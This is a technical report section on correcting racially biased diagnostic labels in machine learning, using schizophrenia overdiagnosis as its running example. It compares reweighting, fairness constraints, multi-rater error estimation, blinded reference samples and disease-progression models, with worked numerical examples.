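### Reweighting the training examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that labels come from people who try to be accurate but have a bias. The true labels satisfy the fairness condition. The recorded ones violate it by some amount but are otherwise as close to the truth as possible. With equal flagging as the condition, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by the same factor for everyone in a group:

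recorded odds = k_g × true odds.

Suppose k is 2 in group A, and take 100 patients whose true probability of schizophrenia is 0.40. Their true odds are 2 to 3, so the recorded odds are 4 to 3, and clinicians diagnose about 57 of them. The developer can correct for this by giving each diagnosis a weight of 1/3 in training and each negative chart a weight of 2/3. The 57 diagnoses then count as 19 and the 43 negative charts as about 29, so the weighted rate of diagnosis is 19 out of 48, or about 40 per cent. This leaves the labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage, since a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

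The developer doesn't know k, so the method searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare the share of each group that the model flags with the share it flags overall.
3. If it flags a group too often, reduce the weight of that group's positive labels and increase the weight of its negative ones. If it flags a group too rarely, do the reverse.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the shares match.

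Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of patients. But the search for those weights stops when the groups are flagged at equal rates, so it finds the right weights only if equal rates are correct.

Multiplying every patient's odds by a constant factor is also a different kind of error from a constant a_g. If clinicians falsely diagnose 24 per cent of patients without schizophrenia, they multiply the odds by about 4.2 for patients with a true probability of 0.10 but by only 1.4 for those at 0.90, so no single weight can correct the labels of both. A constant factor may be more realistic, because it changes the probability most for ambiguous patients, with whom clinicians probably make most of their mistakes. Doubling the odds, for example, raises a probability of 0.02 to only 0.04, but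 raises 0.40 to 0.57.

In the most direct test, Jiang and Nachum took a set of handwritten digits and changed a random 20 per cent of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training on these labels gave 88.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.2 per cent for their method and 97.9 per cent for training on the true labels. But they gave their method the true proportion of twos, 10 per cent. Doing the same in psychiatry would require the true rate of schizophrenia, which is in dispute.

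The other tests used ordinary datasets, which had no better labels to check against. In data on reoffending, the method reduced the violation of equal flagging from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate, measured against the dataset's own labels, rose from 31.5 to 35.4 per cent. Because those labels may be biased, the rise in error doesn't show whether the method worked.

Other methods change individual labels with the same aim. According to Sulaiman and Roy, one of them, *Fair-OBNC* (2024), is designed to bring the training data closer to demographic parity.

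### When a constraint recovers the right model

A developer can also impose the condition as a constraint, by choosing the model that agrees best with the labels among the models that satisfy it. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), research on fairness usually assumes that this reduces accuracy. If the labels are biased, though, the constraint may stop the model from fitting the bias.

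*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates the known result that the most accurate model under such a constraint shifts the usual cut-off of one half by an amount that depends on the group. Shifting the cut-off is also the right correction when a developer knows a_g and b_g. With the constraint, the developer can get a shift without knowing those values.

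This correction can work in the invented clinic with many borderline patients. Clinicians there had diagnosed 54 per cent of the 400 borderline patients in group A and 43 per cent of the 400 in group B, so the unconstrained model flagged 500 patients in group A and 100 in group B. If the model must flag the same number in each group, flagging the borderline patients in both groups would match 35 more charts in group A but 56 fewer in group B than flagging them in neither. The best constrained model therefore leaves them out and flags 100 patients in each group, as a model trained on perfect labels would.

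This depends on the sizes of the groups. If group A made up more than about 61 per cent of the patients, the gain there would outweigh the loss. Under the constraint, the model would then flag the borderline patients in both groups, which would extend the overdiagnosis to group B.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out conditions under which recovery is guaranteed, given unlimited data. They assume that the best possible model flags the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share of people, η, in both, with its mistakes spread evenly. The true rates are therefore equal. One group, a share r of the population, has faulty data. Labellers record a share ν of its positive cases as negative, and only a share β₁ of its positive cases and β₀ of its negative ones reach the dataset. Training under equal detection then recovers the best model if

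(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

If nobody is missing from the data, β₁ and β₀ are both 1. The second inequality then always holds, and the first becomes

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

The developer can use the constraint without knowing ν if they are confident that the inequality holds. When the affected group is at most a quarter of the population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, the inequality holds for any amount of mislabelling.

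These labellers miss real cases, whereas the Cincinnati clinicians made false diagnoses. Swapping the two classes and replacing ν with a_g gives the version for overdiagnosis. The developer must then constrain the model to flag the same share of patients without a recorded diagnosis in each group, because only those labels remain trustworthy.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient under these assumptions. When only the labels are wrong, their conditions for equal flagging reduce to the same simple inequality. Blum and Stangl had dismissed equal flagging as inadequate, but the counterexample they worked out removes people from the data instead of changing their labels. Equalised odds does fail, because with overdiagnosis some of the "cases" in the charts are healthy,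 so the best model appears to miss them in one group and not in the other.

Sharma and Deshpande also let the uncertainty vary between patients, with η as its upper limit. This makes the guarantee weak when some cases are ambiguous. If some patients have a 48 per cent chance of schizophrenia and the groups are equally large, the guarantee holds only for false-positive label rates up to about 8 per cent. They offer a version that works for any population, in which a human instead of the model classifies patients whose chance is near one half. In psychiatry, these would often be the patients a hospital wanted help with.

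### When a constraint makes the model worse

A developer who measures detection against the charts is measuring the wrong thing if some diagnoses are false. Sharma and Deshpande give the relationship. Let D be the share of real cases that a model flags, F the share of people without the disorder that it flags, and π the share of recorded diagnoses that are correct. Then

measured detection = πD + (1 − π)F.

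In the Cincinnati-based example, π was 64 per cent in group A and 90 per cent in group B. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of other patients in both groups. Measured against the charts, it detects 55 per cent of cases in group A and 73 per cent in group B. The model therefore appears to miss more cases in group A, and a developer who enforced equal detection would make it flag more patients in the group that clinicians already overdiagnose.

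Wang and colleagues argue that such constraints can also harm a group whose labels were accurate. In their example, one group of 100 people has accurate labels, while in a second group of 400, labellers record 70 per cent of the negative cases as positive. Half of each group is truly positive, and a model could identify them perfectly from the features. A model trained on the first group alone would be right about everyone in it. They present a single model for both groups that satisfies the constraint by detecting 50 per cent of the recorded positives in each, but it is right about only half of the first group.

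They mistakenly call this the best model that meets the constraint. Flagging everybody also meets it, with 100 per cent detection in both groups, and agrees with 390 of the 500 labels instead of 250. The accurately labelled group does no better under that model, since half of its members are negative. But a shared model with no constraint would also flag everybody, because most of the pooled labels are positive for every kind of person. The harm in this example therefore comes from applying one rule to both groups when four-fifths of the data come from the mislabelled one. With a separate rule for each group, the developer could satisfy the constraint and still classify the accurately labelled group perfectly.

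Their general theorem is more convincing. Suppose two groups are identical except that one has label errors, and a shared model detects a share D of real cases in both. Measured against the labels, the detection rate is D in the accurately labeled group and πD + (1 − π)F in the other, where π is the share of people labeled ill who really are ill and F is the share of healthy people the model flags. When π is below 1, these rates are equal only if D equals F. The model would then flag ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling them apart.

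Wang and colleagues found a similar result in the income data. They flipped 30 per cent of women's labels, left men's unchanged, and trained models with and without the equal detection constraint. The constraint raised the false-alarm rate for men from 47 to 84 per cent. It also lowered accuracy from 80.4 to 73.0 per cent for men and from 91.6 to 88.3 per cent for women.

They propose two remedies. The first combines the corrected penalties described earlier with a corrected constraint, which estimates true detection as

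(1 − b_g) × measured detection + b_g × measured false alarms.

This formula assumes that once the label is known, the model's prediction adds no information about the illness, which is untrue of any useful model. If clinicians make false diagnoses but miss no cases, b_g is zero and the formula leaves measured detection unchanged. A perfect model would still appear to detect only 64 per cent of cases in group A and 90 per cent in group B. Detection can be corrected properly by solving Sharma and Deshpande's equation for D, but that requires π, which in turn requires an estimate of the error rates.

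The second remedy changes the penalty in a different way. For each patient, the software picks two members of the group at random, pairs the prediction for one with the label of the other, and subtracts a multiple of the penalty for this mismatched pair from the patient's own penalty. A model then gains little by predicting whichever label is common in the group. The software divides the result by 1 − a_g − b_g, so that groups with more label error don't count for less. This method eliminated the gap between groups in the German credit data, with an accuracy of 70.0 per cent. About 70 per cent of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everybody would get about the same result. This remedy's constraint also depends on the faulty formula.

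Newer experiments give little reason to rely on fairness training alone. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a fairness penalty and two related methods on pictures of faces that had been outlined in a biased way, and all three gave little or no improvement. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained on correct labels can still be biased against a group. A gap between groups in a model's predictions therefore doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, and a developer who removes the gap may be correcting something other than label bias.

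### The same correction in two worlds

A database with the household survey's rates and 10,000 people in each group would contain 410 diagnoses of Black people and 120 of white people. These counts fit two scenarios in which no case was missed. In the first, the disorder is equally common in both groups, so each has 120 real cases and 290 of the Black people's diagnoses are false. In the second, every diagnosis is correct.

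An uncorrected model flags everyone with a diagnosis. In the best case for the corrections, a model made to flag fewer people always drops the people with false diagnoses first.

| Correction | True rates equal | True rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| None (410 Black and 120 white people flagged) | 290 Black people overdiagnosed | No errors |
| Lower the Black rate to the white rate (120 flagged in each group) | No errors | 290 Black people missed |
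| Move both groups to the average (265 flagged in each group) | 145 overdiagnosed in each group | 145 Black people missed, 145 white people overdiagnosed |

The second row shows the correction most people would have in mind. It makes no errors if true rates are equal across groups, but if the original labels are correct, it misses 71 per cent of Black people with the disorder. If the truth lies in between, with 240 real cases among the Black adults, the correction misses half of them, while leaving the labels unchanged overdiagnoses 170 people.

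The third row is included because assuming equal rates doesn't determine what the common rate should be. Jiang and Nachum's procedure compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so with two groups of equal size it lowers one rate and raises the other. A developer who correctly assumes equal rates can still choose the wrong common rate. If 410 people in each group actually had the disorder and clinicians had missed 290 of the white cases, reducing Black diagnoses to 120 would mean missing 290 Black cases too.

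Requiring equal detection rates doesn't help if detection is measured against the diagnoses in the charts. In the first world, a perfect model would flag 120 of the 410 Black people with a diagnosis, or 29 per cent, and all 120 of the white people with one. The constraint would rule out this model and allow the uncorrected one. In the second world, the constraint would allow the correct model, but that model would also be allowed without it.

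The database is the same in both worlds, so it can't show which correction is right. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods for detecting bias have this limit.

### Whether to equalise anyway

A developer who can't tell whether the true rates are equal across groups might still prefer one kind of mistake to the other. A false diagnosis of schizophrenia can mean years on the wrong drugs, whereas someone whose schizophrenia is missed will often become ill again and be re-examined. If false diagnoses do more harm, equalising the rates looks like the safer choice.

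This argument can be made precise. Let q be the probability that the true rates are equal, and compare the first two rows of the table. Leaving the labels alone causes an expected 290q false diagnoses, while equalising causes an expected 290(1 − q) missed cases. Equalising does less harm if

q × harm of a false diagnosis > (1 − q) × harm of a missed case.

If a false diagnosis is twice as harmful as a missed case, the developer should equalise whenever q is above one third.

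But the balance of harm depends on what happens after the model flags someone. The Danish researchers proposed a focused diagnostic interview, so a false flag would take some of the patient's time and cause some worry, while a missed patient could lose the chance of early treatment. If missing a case were five times as harmful as a false flag, equalising would make sense only if q were above five sixths. Ceccon and colleagues favour equal detection in healthcare because missed diagnoses are especially harmful there, but only where reasonably accurate labels exist. They consider equal flagging most relevant where the truth is hard to establish and a positive decision benefits the person, as with a job or a loan. The truth is hard to establish in psychiatry too, but a schizophrenia diagnosis is hardly a benefit in itself.

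If the assumption of equal rates is wrong, equalising also harms only the group that it was supposed to protect. Everyone whom the model misses in the second row of the table is Black.

The calculation amounts to the usual choice of a cut-off. As far as the developer knows, each of the 290 disputed patients has a probability of 1 − q of being ill, and the developer must decide whether that is high enough to flag them. The fairness condition does not determine q. A better estimate of q could come only from evidence about the patients themselves, and the developer could then use it to set the cut-off without assuming equal rates.

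## Measuring the intended target again

One way to get new evidence about the patients is to ask more clinicians to diagnose them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from several opinions, even when nobody knows any patient's true condition.

### Three opinions on each patient

Their model gives clinician r a false-positive rate a_r and a false-negative rate b_r. It assumes that clinicians err independently, so among patients with the same true condition, one clinician's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is the true rate, the probability that three clinicians all diagnose schizophrenia in a patient is

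p(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃) + (1 − p)a₁a₂a₃.

The other patterns of votes have similar formulas. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain that with R clinicians there are 2R + 1 unknowns, and the votes supply 2^R − 1 independent proportions. Two clinicians supply only three proportions for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three clinicians, who supply seven proportions for seven unknowns.

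The software starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps to find the unknowns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the same steps for combining labels from several language models.

1. Using the current estimates of p and the error rates, calculate each patient's probability of having the disorder given the votes.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate p and each clinician's error rates.

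Suppose the current estimates are p = 0.30 and, for all three clinicians, a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. Two of the clinicians diagnose schizophrenia in a patient and the third does not. If the patient has schizophrenia, the weight of this pattern is 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0243. If not, the weight is 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0017. The probability of schizophrenia is therefore about 94 per cent. In the second step, this patient counts as 0.94 of a case, and as 0.94 of a missed case for the clinician who disagreed.

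Walter and Irwig applied the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The estimated true rate was 5.4 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent by majority vote. The model estimated that the second radiologist missed 36 per cent of cases, while the other two missed 24 and 25 per cent. But Walter and Irwig warn that the first and third radiologists may have made the same mistakes as each other, which would make the second look less accurate than he was.

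They also describe a design that needs only two raters, provided that the two groups have different true rates and each rater has the same error rates in both. This design can't measure racial bias, because it assumes that each clinician is equally accurate with both groups.

### Agreement on the wrong diagnosis

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have schizophrenia, and another 100 have bipolar disorder and hear voices. Three clinicians each diagnose schizophrenia in 90 per cent of the patients who have it and 10 per cent of the other 600. The first two also diagnose it in 90 per cent of the bipolar patients who hear voices, because they give mania too little weight. The third makes this mistake with only 10 per cent of them. The table gives the estimates that Dawid and Skene's method would reach from a large sample of such patients.

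| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with schizophrenia | 30% | 40% |
| False-positive rate, first two clinicians | 21% | 10% |
| False-positive rate, third clinician | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate, first two clinicians | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate, third clinician | 10% | 30% |

The method counts the 100 bipolar patients as cases of schizophrenia and makes the most accurate clinician appear the least accurate. When the first two clinicians diagnose schizophrenia and the third does not, the method gives the patient a 95 per cent chance of having it, but the true chance is 24 per cent.

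If the third clinician shared the bias, the estimated true rate would still be 40 per cent, and all three would appear to have error rates of 10 per cent. With a fourth clinician, a statistician could test whether the votes fit the model, but they would fit perfectly if the fourth shared the bias as well.

Researchers who combine the judgments of language models have the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models agree on a false claim, Dawid and Skene's method can treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is true. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), two of three automated judges make correlated mistakes. A calculation that assumes the judges' errors are independent then picks the opposite of the best label, even though it uses each judge's correct error rates.

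*JABER* (2026) uses a more elaborate model that allows for a shared bias. The model includes a hidden variable for whether the bias is active, and assumes that judgments are independent only once that variable is known. The developer has to specify which features of a case might trigger the bias, though a case can have one of these features without the bias being active. For schizophrenia, a developer could name hearing voices during mania as a trigger, but would still need some correct diagnoses to find out how often it leads clinicians to misdiagnose patients.

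The Cincinnati study had three diagnoses for each of its 195 patients, enough to fit Dawid and Skene's model. But the diagnoses were not independent, and the ward psychiatrists and interviewers shared a bias in diagnosing Black men, so the model could easily have estimated that the blinded experts were missing cases. To use the model safely, a hospital would need at least three clinicians who assess the same patients without seeing one another's conclusions, and some reason to think that most of them don't share the bias.

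### A race-blinded reference sample

A hospital with good reason to trust one set of diagnoses more than another can use the more trusted set to check the other, rather than settle disagreements by a majority vote among clinicians. It can have experts diagnose a random sample of patients from each group again, using the race-blinded procedure from Cincinnati, and compare the results with the charts. The sample has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities, because the charts would look less accurate than they are if clinicians sent the experts only their most doubtful cases.

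The precision of the false-positive label rate, a_g, depends on how many people without the disorder the experts find. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × a_g(1 − a_g) / 0.05²

true non-cases in each group. The last column of the table assumes that 30 per cent of patients have schizophrenia.

| Actual a_g | True non-cases needed per group | Patients to diagnose again per group |
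|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 105 |
| 10% | 139 | 199 |
| 20% | 246 | 352 |
| 24% (Black men in Cincinnati) | 277 | 396 |
| 50% | 385 | 550 |

A hospital that doesn't know a_g in advance should plan for 385, the largest number the formula can give. The Cincinnati team found 17 Black men with mood disorders in 41 months. At that pace, finding 277 would take more than 50 years. Even if the hospital knew each group's rate to within five percentage points, it would know the difference between the two rates only to within about seven.

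The hospital can check fewer patients by using the totals it already has. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for checking software that searches medical records for a disease. Reviewers check every patient the software flagged and a random sample of the rest, then scale up the number of missed cases in that sample to estimate the total among all unflagged patients. The design would work equally well for checking chart diagnoses.

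In the second invented group from the start of the report, clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 410 of 1,000 patients, and 140 of those diagnoses were false. Suppose experts review all 410 and a random 100 of the other 590, and find 5 missed cases among the 100. Each of the 100 stands for 5.9 patients, so clinicians probably missed about 30 cases. The estimate of a_g is then 140 out of about 700 patients without schizophrenia, or 20 per cent, and is accurate to within one percentage point. The estimate of b_g is about 10 per cent, but its interval is wide, from about 5 to 19 per cent, because the experts found only five missed cases.

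That takes 510 reviews. If the hospital only needs a_g to within five points, the experts can review a random sample of 80 patients with a recorded diagnosis and 50 without one, for a total of 130 reviews instead of 352. Fewer reviews are enough because the hospital already knows that there are 410 recorded diagnoses and only has to estimate how many are false.

These figures are for one overall rate per group. Estimating separate rates for each symptom would take more reviews. Tang and colleagues suggest using a pilot sample to find which kinds of patients the errors are concentrated among, then reviewing more of those patients. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases were concentrated among certain patients and made little difference otherwise.

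### Combining the small sample with the large one

A few hundred patients are too few to train most diagnostic models, but a developer can use their data to correct a model trained on many thousands of charts. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) describes one way to do this. The developer trains a first model on the charts, then runs it on the reference patients. Its average prediction for patients the experts judged not to have schizophrenia estimates a_g, and its average for patients they judged to have it estimates 1 − b_g. The developer then trains a second model on the charts, using these rates in a corrected penalty, and also trains it directly on the experts' diagnoses. For racially biased diagnoses, the developer would do this separately for each racial group.

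The developer could also replace each recorded diagnosis with the probability that it is correct. In the second invented group, 270 of the 410 recorded diagnoses, or 66 per cent, are correct. But the probability should vary by patient, because a diagnosis is less likely to be right in someone who has only heard voices while manic than in someone who has heard them continuously for years. Tang and colleagues describe how Zou and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the recorded outcome and the patient's characteristics, then use them to test prediction models. The developer could use them in training too, but should keep part of the reference sample out of training to check whether the correction worked, since the charts can't be used for that.

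### When blinding removes the context

All of this assumes that the experts are right, and Tang and colleagues assume the same of their reviewers. Strakowski and colleagues themselves thought that an accurate diagnosis requires knowing the patient's culture, which blinded experts do not. If the experts mistook ordinary religious experiences for hallucinations and wrongly confirmed 35 of the 140 false diagnoses in the second group, they would find 105 false diagnoses among 665 apparent non-cases and estimate a_g at 16 per cent instead of 20.

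The opposite mistake is also possible. An expert who knows that editors have removed some of the context might decide against a schizophrenia diagnosis when unsure, miss real cases and make the clinicians look worse than they are.

A hospital could measure the effect by having a second panel diagnose some of the same patients from unedited records, with advice from people who know the patients' communities. If the two panels disagreed mainly about whether a belief was a delusion, the likely reason would be missing context. If they disagreed mainly about how long the mood symptoms had lasted, as the interviewers and experts did in Cincinnati, the more likely reason would be knowledge of the patient's race. Editors could also restore some context without revealing race, for example by noting that people in the patient's church commonly report hearing God speak.

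### Training on reported pain

A developer can sometimes avoid relying on experts' judgment by choosing an outcome that patients report themselves. An American study published in 2021 did this for knee arthritis. Radiologists usually grade its severity on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the study reported considerably more pain than other patients, a difference of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the difference only to 9.7 points, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

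The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images of 2,877 people to predict the pain they reported rather than the radiologists' grades. They then tested it on 1,295 other people. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced the racial difference to 6.1 points. The predictions therefore accounted for 43 per cent of the original difference (interval 33 to 56), compared with 9 per cent for the radiologists' grades (interval 3 to 16). The predictions seemed to reflect painful damage that the grading scale did not capture.

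The network was still poor at predicting any one person's pain. Its predictions explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the grades. When the researchers left all the Black patients out of the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grades did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

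Other researchers later found that models could "predict" from the same collection of X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models picked up clues such as differences in equipment between clinics. A pain model could use such clues too, if patients at some clinics were in more pain. The 2021 team had checked for this and found no sign that its network depended on one clinic or on artefacts in the images, but couldn't say which features of the knee the network used.

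Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, predicted pain from 33,138 images at Emory University and found only minor differences in error by race. But the racial groups reported fairly similar levels of pain, and the researchers did not compare the predictions with radiologists' grades, so the study doesn't test the 2021 result.

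Psychiatry has no direct equivalent of a patient's report of knee pain. Patients are the best authority on how much their knees hurt, but they can report only symptoms of schizophrenia, such as hearing voices, not whether they have the disorder. The knee model also used only X-rays as input, so it could learn about pain only through what the images showed. A psychiatric model would probably use clinicians' notes, which may contain the bias that the developer was trying to avoid.

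### Diagnoses that disappear

The later course of the illness is a more promising outcome. In *Modeling diagnostic code dropout of schizophrenia in electronic health records*, Burstein, Tomasi and colleagues (2025) studied 12,739 American veterans with an earlier diagnosis of schizophrenia. Schizophrenia is usually lifelong, so they reasoned that a patient who really has it should keep receiving the diagnosis. If the diagnosis appeared fewer than twice in the last five years of a veteran's records, they counted it as having dropped out and treated that as a rough sign of misdiagnosis.

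They trained a model to predict dropout from earlier diagnoses and prescriptions. Patients who had also been diagnosed with a mood or anxiety disorder were more likely to lose the schizophrenia diagnosis, as one would expect if some of them never had schizophrenia. The researchers then compared the model's scores with the judgments of two psychiatrists who had read 146 patients' charts. The model's AUC was 11.8 percentage points higher than the AUC from counting schizophrenia diagnoses.

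Burstein and colleagues also used genetic evidence, which no psychiatrist could have influenced. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on the risk of an illness. They took a score developed in people of European ancestry and tested how well it distinguished veterans of African ancestry who had a schizophrenia diagnosis from those who did not. When they excluded patients with a mood or anxiety diagnosis, the association between score and diagnosis became 62 per cent stronger. False diagnoses would weaken this association, so the remaining diagnoses were probably more accurate on average.

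Even so, the excluded diagnoses could be correct. The researchers cite a study in which up to 40 per cent of people with schizophrenia also had major depression at some point. Their exclusions left only about 35 per cent of the potential cases, and they suggest that the association may have become stronger partly because the remaining patients were under less stress. The method also works least well where the racial bias seems to be strongest, because if a psychiatrist never recorded a Black patient's mania, there is no mood diagnosis to cast doubt on the schizophrenia diagnosis.

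### How later records repeat the first mistake

A diagnosis may persist because later clinicians copied it, or disappear because the patient stopped seeing a psychiatrist. Suppose clinicians have falsely diagnosed schizophrenia in 100 patients in each of two groups. Over the next ten years, other clinicians withdraw 60 of the false diagnoses in the first group but only 30 in the second, because they more readily believe that patients in the second group have schizophrenia. A developer who then relabels patients by their latest diagnosis will remove 90 errors but leave 40 in the first group and 70 in the second, creating a gap that the original labels didn't have.

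Researchers can measure this kind of problem when a blood test can detect the disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used data on 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a health study that took blood from everyone who joined, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of the participants whose haemoglobin was low enough for anaemia, 62 per cent had no record of the condition. Five years later, clinicians had recorded it in only 31 per cent of those people. The figure was 14 percentage points higher for non-white than for white participants, and differences in severity did not explain this.

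Jeong and colleagues then trained several models to find people with unrecorded anaemia, each on a different kind of label. The one that best predicted who would later receive a diagnosis was the worst at identifying who already had low haemoglobin. A developer who tested the models against later records would have chosen the wrong one. (A low reading is not a diagnosis, and only 26 per cent of the unrecorded participants who returned for another blood test still had one.)

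Experts who don't know the patients' race would have to judge the course of the illness from dated descriptions of symptoms, with all diagnoses removed so that they can't copy them. Employment or housing records would be more independent of psychiatrists, but they are poor evidence of schizophrenia because people can also lose their jobs because of severe bipolar disorder, a false diagnosis or racial discrimination.

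### Modelling how patients reach a diagnosis

If doctors diagnose one group later because they test its members less often, a developer can try to model the testing itself. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, did this for chronic kidney disease with a hidden Markov model. The model treats the stage of the disease as a condition that nobody observes directly and that can change from one six-month period to the next with fixed probabilities.

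| Stage now | No disease next | Early disease next | Late disease next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1 − h | h | 0 |
| Early disease | 0 | 1 − β | β |
| Late disease | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chance h of developing the disease depends on characteristics such as age and weight. In each period, a doctor also tests the patient with some probability, and a test reveals the stage. Patients with early disease have no symptoms, so doctors test some groups much more often than others. The model assumes that doctors are equally likely to test everyone with late disease.

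Their method works because patients in groups that are tested less often tend to have later disease when they are diagnosed. Suppose early disease has a 10 per cent chance of becoming late disease in each period. If doctors test 10 per cent of early cases per period, they will catch about half before the disease progresses. If they test only 5 per cent, they will catch about a third. A group whose patients mostly have late disease at diagnosis therefore probably has many undiagnosed early cases. The software searches for the values of h, β and the testing rates that make the recorded sequence of tests most likely.

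For each undiagnosed person, the developer then estimates the probability that doctors would have found the disease by the end of the study if they had tested that person as often as a well-monitored reference group. The developer uses these probabilities to change some negative labels to positive, then trains a prediction model on the new labels. Real differences in risk between groups remain, because the method equalises only how often people are tested.

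Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the hidden Markov model to 123,460 people in UK Biobank. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period. An ordinary prediction model trained on the recorded diagnoses therefore underestimated the risk for people without diabetes. The hidden Markov model estimated that equal testing would produce 1.55 times as many diagnoses in this group as the ordinary model predicted. Removing race, sex and neighbourhood deprivation from the inputs left the ratio at 1.55. Training on the new labels reduced it to 1.01.

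The hidden Markov model supplied both the new training labels and the outcomes for the test, so the improvement from 1.55 to 1.01 shows that the prediction model learned the new labels well, but not that the labels were right. Simulations give better evidence because the researchers knew the truth. In these, the ratio for the underdiagnosed group fell from 1.34 to 1.01 when all the assumptions held, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the simulated tests missed 10 per cent of early cases and 5 per cent of late ones. The method also estimated the chance of progression in each period at 65 per cent, when the true figure was 10 per cent.

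A check on real patients should be possible, because UK Biobank also used blood tests to measure participants' kidney function when they joined. Jeong and colleagues point out that the hidden Markov method did not use those measurements.

### Why kidneys are easier

The method corrects missed and late diagnoses. It treats every positive test as right and never withdraws a diagnosis, but the main concern about schizophrenia in Black patients is false diagnosis. If applied to psychiatric charts, it would keep every false diagnosis and might add more.

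Kidney disease also suits the model in ways that schizophrenia does not. The model assumes that the disease only gets worse, whereas psychosis can come and go. A urine test that rules out kidney damage leaves a result in the records, but a psychiatrist who rules out schizophrenia may record only the diagnosis chosen instead. Kidney disease has measurable stages, so doctors can tell how late a diagnosis came. The model also assumes that everyone with late disease is equally likely to be tested, which would be doubtful in psychiatry because patients of different races may reach hospital by different routes.

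A psychiatric version would need a false-positive rate for each group, which again raises the question of whether a group has more illness or receives more mistaken diagnoses. Repeated assessments could help to separate the two. Walter and Irwig cite a result showing that testing people with the same imperfect test at three points in time gives seven proportions for five unknowns: the initial rate of the condition, the rates of new cases and of recovery, and the two error rates. But this again requires independent errors, and a psychiatrist who has read the last diagnosis is likely to repeat it, so a hospital would have to hide earlier diagnoses from later assessors. Even then, if those psychiatrists all gave a Black patient's mania too little weight, the method would count their repeated mistake as a lasting illness.
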